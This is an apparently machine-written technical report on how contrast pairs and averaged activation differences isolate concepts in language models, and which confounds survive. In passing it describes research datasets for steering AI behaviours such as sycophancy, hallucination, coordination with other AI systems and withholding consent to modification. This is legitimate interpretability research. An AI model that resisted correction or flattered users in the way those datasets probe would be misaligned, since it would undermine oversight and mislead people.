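# Contrast Pairs and Averaged Activation Differences: Which Context They Cancel and Which They Leave

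## Activations, concept directions and contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that differ, as far as the writer can manage, in only one respect. For example, one statement is true and the other false, or one reply is polite and the other rude. Researchers who study the inside of large language models run both texts through a model, record the numbers it computes on each, and subtract one set from the other. They repeat this over many pairs with different wordings and subject matter, then average the results. They use the average as an estimate of how the model encodes the property, either to detect the property in new texts or to push the model's output towards it. The procedure takes little compute because it needs no training and only one pass through the model per text. Its weakness is that two texts rarely differ in only one respect, and subtraction keeps every difference between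 them.

### What a language model computes for each token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

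In this report, an activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token position. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023, *Activation Addition*). It produces one activation per token after each layer, so a text of ten tokens gives 480 activations.

To represent a whole text with a single activation, one has to choose a layer and a token position. The usual position is the last token because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, self-attention lets that token's vector carry information from all the text before it. Other positions can also work. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict from activations how much happiness a described situation brings. Accuracy was high in the middle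 layers for the activation at the word "happiness" in the prompt, and in the middle and later layers for the activation at the last token.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Adding a vector, which has a length and a direction, moves the activation to another point. The idea behind contrast pairs is that a concept may correspond to a single direction in this space, so that adding the same vector *v* would move the activation from "false" to "true" whatever the sentence is about.

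The idea is older than today's language models. Earlier systems used word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to every word in a vocabulary. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". That suggests a single gender vector which, added to "king", gives roughly "queen". Researchers now call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term.

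The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, on which models represent every feature as a direction, and a weak version, on which they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle. Averaging differences can miss a feature like this. If we pair each day with the day after it and subtract within each pair, the seven difference vectors lead once around the circle and back to the start. Their average is therefore exactly zero, even though the model represents the days as clearly distinct.

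The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since its defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. In one of their examples, GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the word analogies on one test by adding and subtracting vectors, but fewer than 30% on a larger test. In another, Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of a small model trained on records of Othello games. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, tuned to predict some property. Probes for "white stone or black stone" reached only 62 to 75%, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. A researcher who had written contrast pairs about colour would have concluded that the model has no clean direction for the state of the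 board.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) discusses the superposition hypothesis alongside the linear representation hypothesis. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. If so, even a vector that points exactly along the direction for truth would overlap slightly with the directions of many unrelated features.

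The word "direction" can also mean either a displacement, which is the vector from the activation on one text to the activation on its counterpart, or a readout, which is the weights of a probe. Both are lists of 1,600 numbers and look the same in code. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that they follow different rules when the activations are rewritten in new coordinates, so one can't be treated as the other without further assumptions. Contrast pairs yield displacements. A displacement may also work well as a detector, but that requires separate evidence.

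### One pair and its difference vector

"Are cats mammals?" is an example question from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Answering it both ways gives a contrast pair:

- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Are cats mammals? No"

In the first text, the 1,600 numbers in the activation at "Yes" together carry information about the subject (cats, biology), the wording (a short question in English), the position (the end of a short text), the word "Yes" itself, and perhaps the fact that the answer is right. Nothing marks which numbers correspond to which feature, and any one number may contribute to several.

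In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models multiple-choice questions with the answer letter, "A" or "B", already attached, and plotted the activations at that letter. The points always separated by letter, but they separated by the behaviour the answer displayed, such as refusing a request, only from about a third of the way through the model's layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, this separation was missing at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. A researcher who looked only at layer 9 would have found a clear direction for the letter rather than for refusal.

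The difference vector of the pair is the activation on one member minus the activation on the other:

*d* = *a*("Are cats mammals? Yes") − *a*("Are cats mammals? No")

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 1,600. The first depends only on the text's subject and wording, the second on whether the text is true, and the third on its last word. For a question whose correct answer is "Yes", let the "Yes" text have the activation (7, 2, 3) and the "No" text (7, −2, −1). The difference is (0, 4, 4). The 7 cancels, as any shared value would, however large. The remainder combines two differences that Burns and colleagues name explicitly, which are the last word ("Yes" or "No") and whether the text is true. In a real model, the axes do not line up with such properties, so the researcher cannot read off the two parts from the combined vector. Adding more questions whose correct answer is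 "Yes" would not help, because the true text would still always end in "Yes".

Yao and colleagues describe the cancellation in general terms. If the same shift *t* is added to both activations, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other: (*h*₁ + *t*) − (*h*₂ + *t*) = *h*₁ − *h*₂. This applies only to what is the same in both activations, and a topic that two texts share may still affect their activations differently.

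### Comparing and combining difference vectors

With more than one pair, a researcher needs to know whether the difference vectors agree. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *w*) = (*u* · *w*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*w*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two directions drawn at random in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 between two difference vectors is far above chance. For the same reason, a cosine near zero between the vectors for two concepts is weak evidence that the model represents those concepts separately, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, random vectors also have cosines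 near zero.

The obvious way to combine many difference vectors into one is to average them, which gives the mean difference vector. The main alternative is the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. Unlike the mean, it defines only a line, so it has no length and its sign is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues also point out that ranking directions by variance requires a notion of angle and length, which averaging does not. If some of the coordinates are stretched, the mean stretches with them, but a different direction may become the first principal component.

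### From word pairs to sentence pairs

Both tools were already in use on word embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, wanted to find and remove gender stereotypes in an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. They took ten word pairs, among them "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted within each. The ten differences were not even parallel, though ideally they would all have been the same gender vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons, which also apply to whole sentences: each pair has associations of its own, words have second meanings (as when someone mans a station or grandfathers a regulation), and any finite body of text adds noise.

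Some pairs also captured gender better than others. Checking whether a word lies closer to "she" or to "he" gave the right gender for 92% of a list of words that are gendered by definition. With "Mary" and "John" the figure was 75%, presumably because a first name reflects much besides gender. Combining the pairs still helped. One principal component accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than it would for ten random vectors, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction.

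A static word embedding gives "she" the same vector in every sentence, so there is no context to cancel. Models such as BERT and ELMo compute vectors that depend on the whole sentence, so a word pair must be placed in some text before its vectors can be subtracted. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) used templates, fixed wordings that take each word of a pair in turn. Earlier work on measuring bias had used simple templates, such as "This is ..." and "I am a ...". Liang and colleagues instead made templates from natural sentences in Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken review videos, swapping "he" for "she" and the like. They assumed that all sentences share the same gender subspace (a small set of directions), whatever their topic, and reasoned that varied templates would estimate it better.

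Liang and colleagues tested their prediction indirectly. They estimated the gender subspace, removed it from BERT's sentence vectors, and measured how strongly those vectors still linked gendered words with careers, mathematics and science, on a scale where 0 means no link. The average score was 0.354 for the untouched model, 0.298 after removal with bare templates and 0.256 after removal with natural ones. The scores fell in the order they predicted, but the gap between the two kinds of template is modest. They also say that such scores can be used to detect bias but not to show that none is left.

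Language-model methods over the next three years used the same scheme. In 2022 Burns and colleagues paired the two answers to a question and used contrast-consistent search to look for a direction that assigns them opposite truth values, without labels for which answer is right. In 2023 Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference back into the model to change what it writes. Zou and colleagues took the first principal component of a set of paired differences and called it a reading vector. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs.

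Panickssery and colleagues also give the usual justification for this method, which is that the two prompts of a pair are identical except for the answer, so the difference isolates the target behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables". But their own plots, in which the answer letter always separates the activations, show that at least one other variable changes within every pair, and whether it cancels depends on how the pairs are put together. The claim therefore needs to be checked separately for topic, wording, position, the word that marks the answer, and the interactions among these, to see which disappear when the differences are taken and averaged and which remain in the vector named after the concept.

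## What subtraction cancels and what averaging cancels

Subtraction removes what the two members of a pair share, like the 7 in the three-number example. Averaging then removes only the part of the remaining difference that varies from pair to pair. Writing an activation as a sum of named parts shows which step, if any, removes each kind of context.

### An activation as a sum of parts

Take the pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" again. We can write the two activations as

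*a*(true) = *b* + ½*v* + ½λ + *T* + *S* + ½*g* + *e*₁

*a*(false) = *b* − ½*v* − ½λ + *T* + *S* − ½*g* + *e*₂

Here *b* is a baseline, the average activation over all the texts under study. The concept vector *v* enters as plus or minus *v*/2, so the true and false members differ by *v*, and the label-word vector λ enters the same way for "Yes" and "No". *T* is what the template adds and *S* is what the topic adds. The interaction *g* is the difference between the concept's effect in this template and on this topic and *v*. (The label word has interactions too, which the formula leaves out for now.) The terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ hold whatever is peculiar to each text. They are usually called noise, but a model computes the same activation every time it reads the same text, so the randomness comes from which texts the researcher happened to write.

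Such a sum requires no assumptions so far, because *g* and the two *e* terms include whatever the other terms miss. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) similarly splits transformer activations into a global mean, a part for the token's position, a part for the text around it, and a remainder for higher-order effects. The position and text parts are averages with the global mean subtracted, and the remainder is whatever is left, so the parts add up to the activation by construction. The size of the remainder has to be measured.

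Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied when the interaction between task and token becomes negligible. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences, such as the rolls of a biased die, where the model has to infer a hidden "task" (here the die's probabilities) from the rolls so far. On three kinds of sequence, the interaction faded as the sequence grew longer, and the activation approached a plain sum of a global mean, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token. This failed on a fourth kind, in which a string of 20 balanced brackets was scattered among random tokens and no short stretch of the sequence summarised the brackets so far. Additivity therefore depends on what the model has to work out from the text, and it can't be assumed for natural language.

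### What one subtraction removes

Subtracting the false member from the true one gives

*d* = *v* + λ + *g* + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Subtracting one member of a single pair from the other exactly cancels the baseline, the template term and the topic term, however large they are. It also cancels any joint effect of template and topic, such as a wording that sounds odd for animals and natural for cities, because it affects both members equally.

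When the two texts in a multiple-choice pair differ only in the final answer letter, subtraction cancels everything before that letter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The two texts are the same through the opening bracket of the answer, and then one ends in "B" (take the 10 dollars) and the other in "A". The activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at every position before the last letter they are identical at every layer, and subtracting them gives a vector of zeros.

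At that position, the label-word vector remains along with the concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) assumes from the start that several concepts jointly contribute to the difference between two activations. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) give the example of "king" and "queen", a pair that may represent a change of gender, a change of first letter from *k* to *q*, or a drop of one rank in a pack of cards. We can't tell from one difference vector which of these changes it represents.

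### Where interactions come from

If a model simply added up a contribution from each word, *g* would be zero. The layers of a transformer don't work that way.

A template can add the same amount to both members of a contrast pair and still change the difference between their activations. Suppose a unit in a feed-forward network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and that truth adds 1 to the input while falsehood subtracts 1. In a template that adds 3, the outputs are 4 and 2, so the difference is 2. In a template that adds nothing, the outputs are 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. In a template that adds −2, both outputs are 0, so the difference is 0. Most units in current models follow smoother curves, but their differences also depend on the template.

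Attention does something similar. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives its output as a weighted average of the vectors that the available tokens supply, where each token's weight is the exponential of a score. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes each token's share depend on all the others. Suppose the token that carries the truth signal has weight 2. If the other words of a short template have a total weight of 2, the signal reaches the last token at half strength. If the other words of a longer template have a total weight of 8, it arrives at a fifth. If truth also changes the weights, the template's other words contribute in different proportions in the two texts, so subtraction does not fully cancel the template.

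Zhu and Zhu found this dependence when they asked which vector, added to an existing token, would reproduce the effect of an extra prompt token on attention. Their solution depends on the activations of both tokens and of the token that attends to them, so the vector generally changes with the prompt and the context. In OLMo 3 7B, such vectors had positive cosine similarity with a mean difference for safety at the layers they evaluated, which they describe as partial alignment.

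In pairs like Braun's, though, the concept vector itself is a product of interactions in the non-linear layers. Before the first layer, the activations on Braun's two texts differ only by the vector for "B" minus the vector for "A", which is the same for every question. Whether "B" is the impatient choice depends on the options listed above it, and the model can represent that only by combining the letter with the options. A model that only added contributions would produce the same difference for every question, and that difference would contain no information about impatience. The plots by Panickssery and colleagues fit this account, since behaviours separated only in later layers. There is no reason to expect layers that combine a letter with its question to treat all questions alike.

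The treatment is more unequal for some concepts than for others. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied why adding a vector changes some behaviours easily and others hardly at all. For each of 20 concepts, they combined five pairs of opposing prompts with the same 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. They then measured the cosine similarity between every two difference vectors, separating comparisons within one question from comparisons across questions. Disagreement within a question comes from the wording of the prompts, and better prompts can reduce it. For some concepts, the vectors agreed within each question but pointed in different directions from one question to the next. This is an interaction between concept and topic, and rewriting the prompts doesn't remove it.

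Robertson and colleagues divide the similarity within questions by the overall similarity. A ratio near 1 means that the direction is about as stable across questions as within them. Concepts with a higher ratio tended to be harder to steer, but the correlation between the ratio and the best result found for a concept was moderate (−0.46), so a fair part of the difference between concepts must come from something else. The overall similarity alone doesn't show how much the direction depends on a question's wording, because only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible comparisons among 500 vectors are between vectors that share a question.

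### What averaging removes, and how fast

The mean difference vector over many pairs, ordered by label, is

mean of *d* = *v* + λ + mean of *g* + mean of (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Averaging does not change λ if the right answer is always "Yes", nor does it change any other confound, such as true members being one word longer than false ones. The *e* terms vary around zero from pair to pair, so their mean shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs.

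The interaction *g* has two parts. The first is its average over the kind of templates that the researcher uses. If every template is a short question, every difference vector includes whatever short questions do to the concept's effect, and averaging over more short questions won't remove it. The second part is each template's own departure from that average. Averaging shrinks this part by a factor of the square root of the number of templates. Adding pairs to the same template doesn't help, since they all share the same departure.

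With *m* templates and *n* pairs in each, the variance of the mean along any one axis is therefore

σ_T² / *m* + σ_P² / (*m* × *n*)

where σ_T is the spread (standard deviation) from template to template and σ_P is the spread from pair to pair within a template. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the mean and the value on which it would settle with unlimited data.

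Suppose *v* is 4 along some axis, the standard deviation is 0.6 between templates and 2 between pairs, and confounds and shared interactions add a bias of 0.5. With 400 pairs from one template, the variance of the mean is 0.36 + 0.01 and the standard error is 0.61. With 400 pairs split evenly across 20 templates, the variance is 0.018 + 0.01 and the standard error is 0.17. The expected mean is 4.5 in both cases. The last column below combines standard error and bias into the typical distance from the true value of 4.

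| Templates | Pairs per template | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Using forty times as many pairs in one template hardly changes the result, although pairs vary more than three times as much as templates do. By the last row, nearly all of the error is bias.

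The text half of *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a design like those in the top rows. A language model supplied 100 subjects per concept, and each went into the template "a {subject} is {pole}", giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sentences differ only in the last word, so the subtraction is about as clean as possible, and averaging over the 100 subjects cancels what is specific to chefs. But every pair uses the same short declarative sentence without a full stop. If the model represents happiness a little differently there than in a letter or a dialogue, that difference ends up in the vector.

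The same arithmetic applies to topics as to templates. When a design combines every template with every question, as that of Robertson and colleagues does, the variance has three terms, which shrink respectively with the number of prompt pairs, the number of questions, and the product of the two. Their 500 difference vectors contain 100 independent questions but only five independent wordings. How many of each a researcher needs depends on how large these sources of variance are.

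Errors that look small on each axis can add up to a larger error in the direction as a whole. Suppose *v* has length 20 in a model with 1,600 dimensions, and the standard error is the same on every axis. An error of 0.17 per axis gives an error vector about 7 long, and the mean then has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with *v*. An error of 0.61 per axis gives an error vector about 24 long, longer than *v*, and the cosine similarity falls to about 0.6. Real activations spread unevenly over their axes, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

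Interactions that cancel in the mean still have an effect in each context. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which computes averaged activation differences for a network that generates muon pairs, notes that the responses of individual contrast pairs can be large and still cancel in the mean. A mean near zero along some axis may come from contrast pairs that never differ along it, or from pairs that differ strongly in opposite directions.

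Nguyen and Leng assume the most favourable case. They scale each difference vector to length 1 and treat the results as random draws scattered evenly around one mean direction, which they identify with the concept. Under that assumption, the best estimate is the sum of the scaled vectors, and a larger sample brings it closer to the concept. In their experiments on truthfulness and utility, this estimate and the ordinary mean difference pointed in closely similar directions, especially from the middle layers on. But if λ were in every pair, the draws would scatter just as evenly around *v* + λ and the fit would be equally good, so the data cannot establish that the centre is the concept.

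### Pairing and the difference of group means

Many researchers compute the vector without subtracting within pairs. They average all activations on the true texts, average all activations on the false texts, and subtract the second mean from the first. For *n* pairs the two procedures give the same vector:

(1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ(true) − *a*ᵢ(false)) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ(true) − (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ(false)

The mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the two means because the terms of a sum can be added in any order. Braun gives both forms as definitions of the same steering vector and notes that the vector doesn't depend on how the activations are paired. We could shuffle the false texts, so that each is paired with a true text about something else, and get the same vector.

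Suppose that, on some axis, a question about animals contributes 7 and a question about cities contributes 1, while truth adds 2 and falsehood subtracts 2. The true texts then have values of 9 for animals and 3 for cities, and the false texts have 5 and −1. Pairing texts on the same topic gives differences of 4 and 4. Pairing each true text with the false text on the other topic gives 9 − (−1) = 10 and 3 − 5 = −2. The mean difference is 4 in both cases.

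The single differences, however, agree perfectly in the matched version and point in opposite directions in the crossed version. Any method that uses single differences therefore depends on the pairing, including the first principal component, directional agreement, and the scaling to length 1 that Nguyen and Leng use. With the matched pairs, the scaled differences are 1 and 1, which add up to 2. With the crossed pairs, they are 1 and −1, which add up to 0, so the concept disappears from the sum.

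For the spread of the differences, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the general formula. If *U* and *V* are the activations on the two members, then

Cov(*U* − *V*) = Cov(*U*) + Cov(*V*) − Cov(*U*, *V*) − Cov(*V*, *U*)

Cov(*U*) is the covariance, a table of how the numbers in *U* vary together. The last two terms measure how much the two members of a pair vary together from pair to pair. If both members share a topic, these terms are large and the differences vary little. If the members are matched at random, the terms are close to zero and the topic's variation counts twice, once for each member.

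Pairing is therefore a rule for choosing texts. A researcher who writes a false counterpart for every true text gets two groups with the same templates and topics in the same proportions, so the group means differ only in what differs within pairs. Texts can also be paired after they are collected. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) collects activations from a positive and a negative dataset and then pairs them by nearest-neighbour search. If such a search uses each activation exactly once, the mean of the paired differences is still the plain difference of the group means. If it repeats some activations and omits others, it changes the make-up of the groups and may balance them better.

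### Groups with unequal topics

When nobody has balanced the groups, a topic term survives. Let *p*ₖ be the share of topic *k* among the true texts, *q*ₖ its share among the false texts, and *S*ₖ its contribution to the activation. The difference of the group means then contains the extra vector

Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) *S*ₖ

With the numbers above, suppose that 90% of the true texts are about animals and 10% about cities, while the false texts are split evenly. The topic then contributes 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 to the mean of the true texts and 4 to the mean of the false texts. This gap of 2.4 is unrelated to truth, and adding more texts in the same proportions would not reduce it. Templates, text length and style produce the same kind of gap whenever their proportions differ between the true and false texts.

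Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an imbalance of topics can harm steering. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the examples into five topic clusters, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural proportions of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. For each dataset, they computed a vector for every concept by subtracting the average over all concepts from that concept's mean activation. On the skewed data, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 on the natural data, a loss of 46%. Deleting the component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic seems to account for the loss. The skew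 was severe and deliberate, and the experiment did not measure how often ordinary datasets are this skewed.

Zhu and Zhu state the assumption behind all such vectors in an appendix. They write an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder, and note that the difference between the two group means approximately isolates the target direction when the other components have similar means in both groups. Topic or style can therefore vary by any amount within each group, as long as the averages match between groups.

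Their own experiments meet this condition to very different degrees. To get a direction for a required answer format, they used 50 mathematics problems and subtracted the mean activation on the bare problems from the mean on the same problems with a formatting instruction at the end. The two sets of texts have the same subject matter, but those with the instruction are longer. For safety, they took one group from a dataset of benign requests and the other from a dataset of harmful ones. This design doesn't ensure that the groups match in subject, length or vocabulary, so a researcher can check the assumption only by comparing the texts in the two datasets.

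## Writing pairs that differ in one respect

Writing matched texts from the start is often easier than checking whether two finished datasets match. Most methods put the same content in both members of a pair and change as few tokens as possible. They differ in which tokens change, where the researcher reads the activation, and what else changes along with the concept.

### One question with two answers

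Burns and colleagues wrote each question twice, once with each possible answer. For "Is 22+59=237?", the version ending in "No" is the true one. Some tasks use other labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 wordings (9 on average) for each of ten datasets and balanced the examples so that both labels were correct equally often. They read the activation at the last token, by default in the last layer.

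Reading the activation at the label puts the label word's full effect into every difference. This effect is harder to undo with task labels such as "Positive" and "Negative", because the difference between those words carries some sentiment of its own, whatever the review says. "Yes" and "No" are unrelated to films, but they are related to agreement. Burns and colleagues deal with the label word afterwards, by normalising the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.

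### A question about a text, or an instruction before it

Zou and colleagues use two templates. Their concept template starts with an instruction to "Consider the amount of" some concept, such as truthfulness, in the text that follows, called the stimulus. It ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness is". By default they read the activation at the last token, "is". They can also read it at the name of the concept. In a model that processes text from left to right, this has to be the second "truthfulness", because the first comes before the stimulus.

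The token at the reading position is the same in every text, so no label word enters the difference directly. But Zou and colleagues subtract the activation on one stimulus from the activation on another, and the two stimuli can differ in subject, length and wording as well as in truth. They report better results when the stimuli in a pair differ only in the concept. A set typically has 5 to 128 stimuli. Because the template ends just before the model's answer, the activation at the last token probably reflects the word the model is about to write, such as "high" or "low", as well as the property of the text.

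The function template is for behaviours, such as lying. The researchers keep a user's instruction and a finished reply fixed, usually both from a general instruction dataset, and change only a prompt that accompanies the instruction. The experimental prompt calls for the behaviour and the reference prompt does not. The researchers cut the reply off after each token and read the activation at the last remaining token under both prompts, so a reply of 100 tokens yields 100 difference vectors. These vectors are far from independent because they share one instruction and one reply.

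At each reading position the two texts have the same token, so any difference in activations must come from the prompt through attention. But the same pair of prompts is used with every instruction, so averaging over instructions keeps the effects of every difference in the prompts' wording. Panickssery and colleagues wrote a pair of this kind to compare steering with prompting. One prompt tells the model to coordinate with other AI systems at every opportunity. The other forbids this and adds that the model should "always take the side of humans", so the two differ in loyalty to humans as well as in coordination. The fixed reply can also affect the difference. An honest reply fits a prompt to be honest but contradicts a prompt to lie, so the difference may include the mismatch between prompt and reply.

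### An answer letter at the end

In one of the multiple-choice questions that Panickssery and colleagues used, the developers ask the model to consent to a change that would make it use more slang. Option (A) is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option (B) is "No, I don't consent to this change". The two prompts in the pair differ only in the final letter, where the researchers read the activation. The number of pairs ranged from 290 for corrigibility (the willingness to accept such changes) to 1,000 for hallucination and for sycophancy.

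This design works only if the model connects the letter with the option it stands for. To check, Panickssery and colleagues had Llama 2 continue writing after each letter. In one question, a Sikh user asks which of two views of the faith the model agrees with. After the letter for the sycophantic option, the model wrote a paragraph praising the faith that began "As a Sikh". After the other letter, it still called the user's choice valid before mentioning other spiritual paths. Changing the letter changed the behaviour but did not always fully reverse it.

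Subtraction cancels the wording of the options but not the choice between them, so anything the chosen options have in common remains in the average. For hallucination, GPT-4 wrote questions with a false premise, such as one about how the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, brought the United States into the First World War. One option accepts the premise and the other rejects it. Because the hallucinated answer always accepts the premise, the average over these questions can't separate inventing facts from agreeing with the user.

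Researchers have reused the format to study social bias. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) turns sentences from StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes, into A/B questions. It claims that taking the difference between paired prompts removes "contextual noise" and retains only the bias direction. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) pairs two copies of each question from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, that differ only in the answer letter (A, B or C). The positive copy has the less stereotypical answer.

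In half of BBQ's scenarios, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct option is that nobody can tell. In the example from *Shifting Perspectives*, Mistral 7B Instruct names "David Li" without steering and chooses "Can't answer" with steering. If many of the positive members of the pairs decline to answer, the vector represents declining to answer as well as a lack of bias.

### Two words or two sentences

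Turner and colleagues use the smallest design, a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtract one word's activations from the other's at every position and add the resulting sequence of vectors to the model's activations at a chosen layer. With only one pair, averaging can't remove anything, so the difference includes whatever else distinguishes the two words, such as their frequency and usual neighbours. For weddings, a topic with no obvious opposite, they pair the word with an empty string, so hardly anything about the word cancels.

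Their method pads the shorter prompt on the right until both have the same number of tokens, but equal length doesn't guarantee that matching words line up. Take their pair "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". If each word is one token, the subtraction pairs "talk" with "do", "about" with "not", "weddings" with "talk" and "constantly" with "about", then pairs padding with "weddings" and "constantly". Only the "I" cancels. The vector still worked in the example they print, where a sentence about going up to a friend continued with talk of a wedding, so a poorly matched pair can produce a vector that steers as intended.

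Turner and colleagues also note that "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings" are both about weddings, yet the difference between their activations steers the model towards the topic. If the topic had cancelled, only the contrast between love and hate would remain. The result suggests an interaction, in which the model's activation at "weddings" depends on whether the speaker loves or hates the subject.

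| Design | Tokens that differ | Reading position | What changes along with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered "Yes" or "No" | The label at the end | The label | The label word |
| Question with task labels | The label at the end | The label | The label word, including its own sentiment |
| Concept template | Some or all of the stimulus | The last token, the same in every text | Subject, length and wording of the stimulus, and probably the word about to follow |
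| Function template | The prompt | Every token of the reply | Wording and length of the prompt, and how well the reply fits it |
| Multiple choice | The answer letter | The answer letter | The letter, and whatever the chosen options share |
| Two words | The whole text | Every position | Every other property of the words |
| Two sentences | One or more words | Every position | Other words, if the sentences fall out of line |

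### Concepts without a strictly minimal pair

Some concepts can't change on their own. To make "Paris is in France" false, a writer has to change an entity, for example to "Paris is in Germany". The difference then contains truth plus whatever separates France from Germany. A second pair can cancel this. "Berlin is in Germany" and "Berlin is in France" use the same two countries the other way round:

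*d*₁ = *v* + (France − Germany)

*d*₂ = *v* + (Germany − France)

The mean of the two is *v*, if we ignore interactions. This works only if each country appears as often in the false texts as in the true ones. If a writer pairs European capitals with countries drawn from the whole world, the true texts all name European countries and many false ones do not, and averaging won't remove that difference. Swapping the countries also doesn't remove differences that depend on the combination of city and country. "Paris" and "France" often appear together in ordinary text, so the true sentence is usually also the more familiar one. A writer can keep the entities and insert "not" instead, but negation causes its own difficulties.

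The true and false texts in a pair can also differ in who wrote them. Zou and colleagues built one set of stimuli from six example questions that come with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They used the benchmark's true answers and had Llama 2 13B Chat write a false answer to each question, so truth and authorship changed together. In another set, the same model wrote five question-and-answer pairs of varying truthfulness, so authorship stayed constant. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, the two sets gave almost the same accuracy on TruthfulQA's hardest multiple-choice task (60.7% and 60.6%). The difference in authorship seems to have done little harm there, but both sets were very small and this was only one benchmark, so the result may not hold for other data.

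Style poses a similar problem because changing it can also change the content. For example, an explanation of transformers for a specialist contains facts that one for a novice leaves out. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, call this the content pollution problem. They argue that subtraction isolates style only when the two texts match extremely closely in content, and that such parallel texts take a lot of work to write.

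They instead keep the text the same and change the model. They train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on texts in one style, with a training objective that pulls texts of the same style together and pushes the two styles apart. They then run each text through the model with and without the adapter and subtract one result from the other. Both runs use the same text, so its content is identical. The formal and informal training texts may still differ in topic, however. If the formal ones were mostly about law and the informal ones about football, the adapter could learn the subject along with the style, so topics need to be matched in the training data instead of in the pairs.

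In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method of Wang and colleagues performed modestly better than a version of contrastive activation addition (the method of Panickssery and colleagues) that averages activations over the whole reply. When steering towards complex explanations, it reached a difficulty score of 8.42, compared with 8.00 for the averaged version. When steering towards simple explanations, where lower is better, the scores were 2.77 and 2.85.

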